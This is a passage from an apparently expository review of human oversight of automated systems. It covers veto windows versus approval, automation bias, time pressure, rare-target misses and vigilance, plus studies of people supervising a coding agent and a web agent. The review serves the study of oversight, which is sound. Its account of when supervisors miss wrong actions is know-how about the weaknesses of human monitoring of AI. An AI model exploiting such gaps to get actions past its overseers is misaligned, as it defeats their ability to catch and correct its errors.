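In the laboratory report, supervisors at the super-active level correctly called off an arming or a firing 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight cases they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but didn't require waiting for the countdown. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the problem instead of clicking on whatever box appeared. Most of the successful oversight therefore happened outside the veto, through people who had received the decisive information in a message with a sound and had a way to change the plan.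 This may be more useful to designers than the comparison between levels.

If the 13 cancellations concerned 13 different targets, the catch rate at this level was about 85%. That is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Roughly one planned strike in eight was wrong, headquarters announced every one of them, and the supervisors knew that somebody was watching. By contrast, the hospital's supervisor gets no message when a transfer is a backup, and sees perhaps one wrong disconnection in several years.

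Cummings and Mitchell conclude that execute-unless-vetoed may be unsuitable where a wrong action has very serious consequences, as in releasing a weapon, even though it scored higher overall. They consider it more appropriate for missions such as reconnaissance. The advice is reasonable, but it is based on how serious a mistake would be. Their data don't show that people caught fewer wrong shots with a veto than they would have by approving each one.

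### Approval under time pressure

Requiring approval helps only if the person can see what is wrong with the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, whose flight computers can carry out a descent. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation could not act without the pilot's consent, and every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

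The conflicts were of the two kinds that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break a rule or another restriction on the flight, or be impossible to follow, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

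Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let wrong actions go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. For example, when a 757 pilot enters a different landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, on the assumption that the new runway needs a new profile. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions. A pilot who checks the screen will see the new runway, but has no particular reason to look for missing restrictions.

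Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do. People check for what they expect, so they can miss an unexpected side effect unless the display draws attention to it. A designer can't infer from this form of approval that the pilot understood what the computer would do.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were each associated with poor detection. Telling people to be suspicious of the machine may therefore not improve detection.

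The experiment didn't include a veto condition, so it can't show whether these pilots would have done better or worse with a veto. It does show that pilots can be under time pressure even without a timer, because a descending aircraft keeps losing altitude while the pilot thinks, and other instructions arrive. In the catch-rate formula, approve-to-execute protects against an unfinished decision. It doesn't raise the second factor, the chance that the decision is right, and may lower it if the pilot hurries to keep up.

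*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred approve-to-execute, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preferences shifted toward execute-unless-vetoed when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The shift makes sense for less critical tasks, where a wrong action does little harm. It is more worrying when pilots are busy, because they are also less able to check the automation's decisions. Most respondents (78.2%) said that automation had surprised them before.

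### Intervening too early or too late

A supervisor may also have the right and the time to step in but not know when she should. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Under proposals for "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would take over only in exceptional cases. This is management by exception in a broad sense, since there is no countdown and the controller can intervene at any point.

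Since no such system existed, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in one. They showed four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a static picture of a future radar screen, gave them mock rulebooks and asked them to resolve each incident together. They set no hard time limit so that the group could explore as many solutions as possible.

In the incident described most fully, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reporting also failed just after it reported starting a climb, so nobody knew how high it was. Nobody knew where it was going either. One controller expected it to make for the nearest suitable airport, another expected it to hold near its destination until its scheduled arrival time, and its flight plan suggested it would head for its home base.

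The controllers first considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the traffic twice as far apart as necessary. They also considered letting the pilots keep control but announce every maneuver, which would have flooded the controller with messages. Taking over only the aircraft at the front was no better, because nobody could predict what those behind would do. A general warning would have been of little use unless the controllers knew where the silent aircraft was. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" and another pointed out that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

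Dekker and Woods call the underlying problem a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong and must restrict many aircraft, not yet knowing which ones are affected. That slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits will learn which aircraft are in danger, but by then may have time to give detailed instructions to only a few, while the rest continue to fly as they like. Controllers therefore have to consider when and how to intervene together.

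Experience may not resolve the dilemma either. After a late intervention and a near miss, controllers tend to step in earlier. But when they step in early, they never find out whether they needed to, so they may drift back to intervening late until there is another near miss. Vetoes can have the same problem. The hospital can check the next morning whether the transfer was a backup, but an officer who stops a drone strike may never learn whether the target was hostile.

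A veto window alerts the supervisor when she needs to pay attention, but Dekker and Woods would expect this to shift the dilemma to the machine's design rather than resolve it, because someone has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. They argue that such alarms typically come either too early to mean much or so late that the human takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. They would prefer a machine that continuously shows how much effort it needs to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can ask questions before she has to decide. In the hospital, the program might show her the unusual transfer as soon as it began to look suspicious, rather than only after it had decided to disconnect the server.

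The study describes in detail how a few experts reasoned. The researchers didn't measure error rates or compare designs, and they chose incidents that would strain the system. They concede that practice with the new rules might help a little, but they didn't test their claim that training can't remove the dilemma. The absence of a hard time limit strengthens one part of their case, because experienced controllers still couldn't agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over or how much control to take. More time would have helped only if the controllers had used it to learn more about the silent aircraft.

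### More automation and the cost of failure

Individual experiments are too small to establish a general pattern, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the designs by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of the job or does more within a stage. A higher degree improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

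With a veto window, the routine cases are actions that are right, and the failures are actions that someone should stop. The meta-analysis therefore implies that a more automated design will usually look better but do worse when oversight matters. The MIT experiment only partly fits this prediction. The super-active level had the highest score and more wrong strikes than the two levels just below it, but the manual level had the most wrong strikes.

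The harmful effects were most likely to appear when designs moved from machines that help people analyze information to machines that help select the action. The machine picks the action in both approve-to-execute and execute-unless-vetoed designs, so the meta-analysis is better evidence against letting the machine choose than for preferring approval to a veto.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the trade-off exists in realistic work. They didn't find the pattern that the meta-analysis predicts when they tested professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, and they doubt that results from simplified laboratory tasks carry over to complex workplaces. When automation fails, trained crews can use procedures, colleagues' help and years of experience, which participants in a short experiment usually lack.

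Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in 2020 that the simulator experiment hadn't properly tested the effect. They thought it used an unsuitable kind of automation, lacked a measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. The objection about numbers is serious because a small experiment can miss a real difference, which is also why the MIT experiment couldn't show that its four levels were equally safe. But the objection leaves open whether the lumberjack effect holds for experienced crews, and laboratory estimates of its size would be a poor basis for predicting how many wrong actions such a crew would stop.

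## Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

Cummings and Mitchell blamed automation bias for wrong strikes in their drone experiment, but eight strikes were too few to show it. Psychologists had already measured the bias more directly, by planting errors in an automated aid and counting the ones people caught.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction even though other information in front of them contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The hospital's supervisor would make a commission error if she let the program disconnect a server without opening the change log that lists the backup. She would make an omission error if she overlooked a slow theft on her traffic display because the program hadn't flagged it. A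 veto window gives her a chance to correct only the wrong disconnection, because no countdown starts when the program misses something.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched a set of gauges. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

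Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions and caught the other 35%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. The experiment didn't test a veto, but the catch rate might be even lower with one, because these students had to press a button to follow a wrong instruction, whereas a supervisor with a veto only has to do nothing.

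On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were right, but they put both figures at about 82%. Evidently, people can know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. As in the drone experiment, whether the aid is worth using depends on how harmful the errors it introduces are compared with those it prevents.

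### Steady reliability and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that people monitor a machine less well when its performance is steady. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system checked for engine malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some volunteers and switched between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the variable system detected 82% of the malfunctions that it missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant system. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, and volunteers monitored a constant system poorly even when its reliability was low.

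In a further experiment, monitoring was the volunteers' only task, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. Trust therefore only partly explains their poor performance in the main experiment, where they also had other work to do and the automated task was the one they could neglect without immediate consequences.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency and automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one. This is often sensible, since the machine is usually right. But each harmless lapse encourages the next, so monitoring declines as long as nothing goes wrong. Less attention leads to omission errors when the machine fails to flag a problem and to commission errors when it gives bad advice. A person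 may also look at a gauge that contradicts the machine and not take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove them.

The hospital's program, right 400 times in a row, is an extreme case of steady reliability. If the supervisor also answers the phone and handles other alerts, this account predicts that she will check the program less and less, although each veto window prompts her to look at the screen again. Giving her fewer other duties should help more than telling her to be careful.

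### Shorter deadlines and reliance on the machine

Some experiments have found that people rely more on automation when they have less time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task, and depended on it more when time was short. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes related work by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very good aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues also found that people planning missile strikes used automation more often when time was short, though their overall strategy didn't change significantly.

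In an airport luggage screening experiment, by contrast, time pressure made people less accurate but didn't make them depend more on an automated aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. Participants moved a small window over each image to reveal it piece by piece. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a threat. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5.

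A plausible explanation for the conflict is that the earlier studies used much harsher deadlines, which, as Rieger and colleagues point out, may have left people little choice but to follow the advice. The aid in their own study was also no more accurate than the people it was meant to help, who got 88.3% right without it and 86.3% with it, so relying on it more would not have helped them. A deadline probably increases reliance when it reduces a person's own accuracy well below the machine's, and a person with a few seconds to check a highly reliable system is in that position.

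A short deadline can do harm even if reliance stays the same. In the luggage experiment, sensitivity fell from 2.81 with 10 seconds to 1.96 with 5, and participants wanted stronger evidence before they reported a threat. As a result, they missed more threats. They also searched less of each harmless bag before deciding. The experiment resembled a veto window in that a participant who didn't answer in time counted as having reported no threat. Some of the extra misses may therefore have been unfinished searches.

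These results make short veto windows look worse than they did in the earlier worked example, which assumed that the supervisor judged equally well in a window of any length. If halving her time reduced her sensitivity as much as it did in the luggage experiment, from about 2.6 to 1.7, and she still stopped 1% of right actions, she would recognize only about 28% of wrong ones instead of 60%. The comparison is rough because checking an X-ray image is different from checking a change log, but it suggests that haste makes her judgment worse as well as making her less likely to finish.

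The order in which people see the evidence also matters. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the machine's advice came first, time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, time pressure reduced performance only for those without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A veto window normally puts the machine's decision first, which is the less favorable order. Reversing the order would mean asking the supervisor for her own view before showing her the program's decision, and few systems that need a veto window leave time for that.

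In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) later had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. An automated aid did reduce the effect of time pressure, but people searched less when they had it and again did worse than the aid alone. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* used a task closer to supervising drones, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25, and showing them more of the machine's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

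### Knowledge and professional experience

Most of these participants were students or other novices, so the results may overstate how much a trained supervisor would rely on the machine. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a much broader group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to follow it, but this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a new supervisor more trusting before further learning makes her more careful. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Their participants also had no training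 for the task and little at stake.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among the most experienced.

Doctors trained in AI can still show automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnostic cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

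### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent that writes code or uses websites gives its supervisor much more to check than a gauge or an X-ray does. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two it passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

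Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the outcome was recorded, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one thing beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its work, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect only about half the time. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

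Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of their misses. A supervisor's sense that she has checked properly is therefore a poor guide to whether she has. Skill at the task was a better guide. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. If finding a wrong action requires this kind of check, a 20-second veto window is too short.

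Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people pay more attention to a machine after it fails and less once it succeeds again. If the effect is real, a supervisor who becomes more alert after a failure may lose that alertness after just one correct action.

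There are good reasons to doubt it, however. The 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects they met before that round's visible failure. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. The published counts are also inconsistent. They add up to 13 of 35 defects resolved (12 plus 1), or 37%, but the overall rate given for defects that came after a visible failure is 40%, which implies 14. One more success among the 11 would double the lower rate.

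A study of web agents seems more encouraging. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, and could stop it. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their detailed results show improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two.

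Much of the avoidance was due to the agent itself. Working alone, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs and asked for confirmation at the other five. With people supervising, the avoidance rate was at least 91% for each of those 11 designs, but it ranged from 25% to 82% for the other five. In the recordings, letting the video play counted as approval, so where Operator would have waited for an answer, the experiment came close to execute-unless-vetoed. People let the manipulation through in almost half of those cases.

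The comparison with people working alone also doesn't account for unnecessary interruptions. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping it protected them from manipulations they hadn't noticed. But every website contained a manipulative design, so the experiment couldn't show how often participants would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

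Participants' attention narrowed while they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and overlooked the alternatives, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made its choices. A supervisor who only follows the agent's steps can notice when one looks odd, but would find it hard to notice a better option elsewhere on the page.

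### What training and accountability change

Telling people to check the machine has had disappointing results. In a second experiment, Skitka and her team gave 144 students the same kind of flight task, alone or in pairs. The team told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

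Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference. Students who received it followed 43% of the wrong instructions, while those with ordinary training followed 64%. The explanation didn't reduce omission errors. The attention-based account can explain why it helped with only one kind of error, because a wrong instruction reminds a forewarned person to look at the gauges, while an event that the aid misses doesn't. On that reasoning, the training should help a supervisor with a veto window when the program announces a wrong action, but not when it fails to detect an attack.

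Adding a second person to watch the instruments made no significant difference to either kind of error. The partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether a colleague with no other duties would help. It is evidence against expecting a second, busy person at the same screen to double the protection.

Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterward. They made additional checks just as often, but were better at recognizing a defect when they found one. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants did not become better at judging their own work, and their confidence remained almost as high as before.

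Holding people accountable has had mixed effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference, but that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more conscientious, so the finding doesn't show that an employer can create the same habit. Pilots were also prone to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. A supervisor may therefore misremember what was on her screen when an investigator asks about a wrong action.

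All these experiments were short, but supervisors may lose the skills they need after months of relying on a machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is already a danger with AI agents. They recommend that organizations teach overseers to recognize fatigue, rotate them through the role and give them regular practice at the underlying work. The coding study gives some support for regular practice, since the better programmers caught more defects, but it didn't follow anyone long enough to see whether their skill declined.

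## Experiments on rare threats and why observers miss them

The machines in most of the automation-bias experiments made mistakes far more often than the hospital's program, which might wrongly disconnect a server once in several years. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

### From common targets to very rare ones

For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled the X-ray images at an airport checkpoint. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

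Many real targets are rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. For *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These percentages refer to particular kinds of item, such as one type of weapon, not to illegal items in general. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same amount. A supervisor who has learned to catch misread backups may therefore miss a kind of mistake that the program has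 never made before.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and in newly trained US airport screeners, whom Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2013.

### Stricter standards and shorter searches

Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms. People may shift their decision criterion, demanding stronger evidence before they call something a target. They may also lower their quitting threshold, giving up the search sooner. In the hospital, a supervisor with a stricter criterion would open the change log but dismiss an entry that only partly matched the transfer, while one with a lower quitting threshold wouldn't open the log at all.

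A stricter criterion can be a rational response to rarity, as the earlier calculation showed. Giving up early saves time and effort, but it leaves the observer with less information, whatever the stakes.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tried to separate the two mechanisms. They first tested a simpler explanation, that people rush whichever answer is frequent. In a simulated luggage search, they put a target in 98% of the bags. If the explanation were right, people should have rushed the answer "present". Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes their finding that these answers were no faster than usual, although false alarms rose. People also took longer to answer "absent".

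In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied the prevalence of targets over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target did not. A change of criterion alone would explain the pattern of errors but not the shorter searches, so Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion and how long people search before answering "absent".

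Later studies disagree about whether observers miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, which supports early quitting. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that explanation for moving displays, which resemble a live monitoring screen more than a still X-ray does. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, the dullness of the job causes many of the misses, and a more engaging shift would help more than clearer evidence on the screen.

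### Misses that people notice a moment later

Some misses happen because the observer presses the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people search for tools among everyday objects. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
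|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could press a key to correct their answers, they no longer missed more tools at 2% prevalence than at 10%. Fleck and Mitroff infer that people had often seen the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Participants used the key almost exclusively to correct misses, so it added hardly any false alarms.

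This is the closest thing to a test of an undo button. It suggests that a supervisor who approves one request after another will sometimes realize a second too late that she should have refused, and that a short delay or a way to reverse the action would let her correct some of these mistakes. Under execute-unless-vetoed, she doesn't have to press anything to let an action through, so she can't make this particular slip. But she may still recognize a problem just after the timer runs out. The hospital could let her reconnect a server with one click, but a missile strike can't be undone.

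Haste can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly didn't eliminate the effect. Fleck and Mitroff reply that the delay may have been too short, or that people may have started searching later. They also cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while people searching for tools took less than 3 seconds on average. A veto window of a few seconds is closer in length to the tool search.

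### Decline over time on watch

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a person keeps watching, whereas the low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, trace the research on the decrement to Mackworth, who in 1948 had British radar operators watch a clock-like hand for occasional jumps. The operators missed more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes. Their performance reached its lowest level after about half an hour, and short breaks restored it.

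The size of the decline depends heavily on the task. In See and colleagues' meta-analysis of 42 studies, the decline was generally greater when events came faster. No signal in those studies lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so a moment's inattention could make an observer miss one. Luggage screeners can stop the belt and look for as long as they need. Speed and colleagues report mixed results for them, with some studies finding no decline. A veto alert falls between these two cases. It stays on the screen for a while and may come with a sound, but it expires, and a 3-second window is only twice as long as the longest signal in the meta-analysis.

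European Union rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested that limit with 71 professional screeners who worked for an hour. Those who took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes detected no more than those who worked straight through, but reported less distress. In a four-month trial at an airport, the detection rate fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez measured that fall at two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes. However, screeners in the four-month trial could stop whenever they felt tired, so the trial doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

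Buser's laboratory study also shows how the effects of rare threats can be confused with those of time on watch. Buser told the screeners how common threats would be, but their criterion for reporting one kept shifting during the first 20 minutes as they experienced that frequency for themselves. When threats were rare, the screeners became less inclined to report one, although they could still distinguish threats from harmless items just as well. A manager who saw only the falling number of reports might blame fatigue and order more breaks, which would not correct the shift in criterion.

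Watching live video for threats may be harder than inspecting bags. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation in which people monitored several security cameras for two hours. When only two threats appeared, participants missed about 45% of them, although the threats were obvious. A supervisor who must notice attacks the program didn't flag is in a similar position. Rotation and rest may help her more than they help someone who only answers alerts.

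### Practice targets and test threats

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they had not yet examined. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they also had to say whether that item was a target.

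*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues tested the idea again with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials at 10% prevalence, with and without 50 extra trials that revealed the right answer. For some students, the extra trials came in one burst, and half contained a target. For others, they were scattered through the session, and all contained a target.

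Both versions significantly improved detection in the ordinary trials, by similar amounts. Students also searched longer before answering "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. False alarms didn't rise significantly and stayed below 2.2%. That rate is high for a veto, though low for a letter search. In the earlier worked example, a supervisor who stopped 2% of correct actions instead of 1% would make about 1,000 more false vetoes per 100,000 actions.

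The more serious limit is that the benefit depended on how closely the scattered trials resembled the target. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the scattered trials helped most with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If the hospital sent its supervisor test alerts about misread backups, she would probably get better at recognizing misread backups, but she might get little better at catching a failure that nobody had thought to include in the tests.

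Airports already test screeners during real work by projecting an image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals the answer. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. The airport aimed to insert a threat into 2.9% of images. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the covert tests. A screener whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

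The scores therefore help distinguish good screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch. Projected items were easier to detect than real ones, and in earlier research screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. The airport had no comparison group without test threats, so its data can't show whether the tests made anyone better at finding real ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

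Screeners may also relax when they learn from the software that an item they reported was not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that people who see threats only as projections may then assume that the bag is safe. They recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

It is difficult to collect enough tests when alerts are rare. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 tests per screener for a minimally reliable score, and more once most screeners scored above 90%. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the hospital's 400 alerts a year would include about 12 tests, so a single supervisor would need more than eight years to reach 100. Raising the apparent prevalence to 10%, as in Becker's ordinary trials, would take about 44 test alerts a year, which a hospital could manage. A system that takes 100,000 actions would need about 11,000 tests to reach the same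 10%.

### Changing the feedback without changing the work

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a related remedy outside the laboratory. On a commercial platform, 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which counted as cancerous in the task. Two-thirds of the images were the real work. Of these, 20% showed blasts, and people never learned the correct answers. They got immediate feedback on the other third, where the researchers set the share of images showing blasts at 20% for some people and 50% for others.

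When blasts made up 20% of both streams, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback stream, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The prevalence people experience during feedback can thus change how they judge the rest of their work, even when the prevalence in that work stays the same.

The reason is less clear. The richer feedback stream raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. It also changed what earned prizes, because the platform ranked people by their performance on the feedback images. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right on 50% of those images with the richer feedback, compared with 80% without it. People may have adjusted to the rewards as much as to the share of blasts they saw.

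Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average with the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α · ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where p is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one. The images with known answers determine α, which stretches or compresses the estimates, and β, which shifts them all up or down. The correction was necessary because the crowd's estimates were too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the crowd rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts really were. With 20% prevalence in both streams, the crowd's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while the corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%. Correcting each person's answers separately did not have this benefit and raised individual misses to about 60%.

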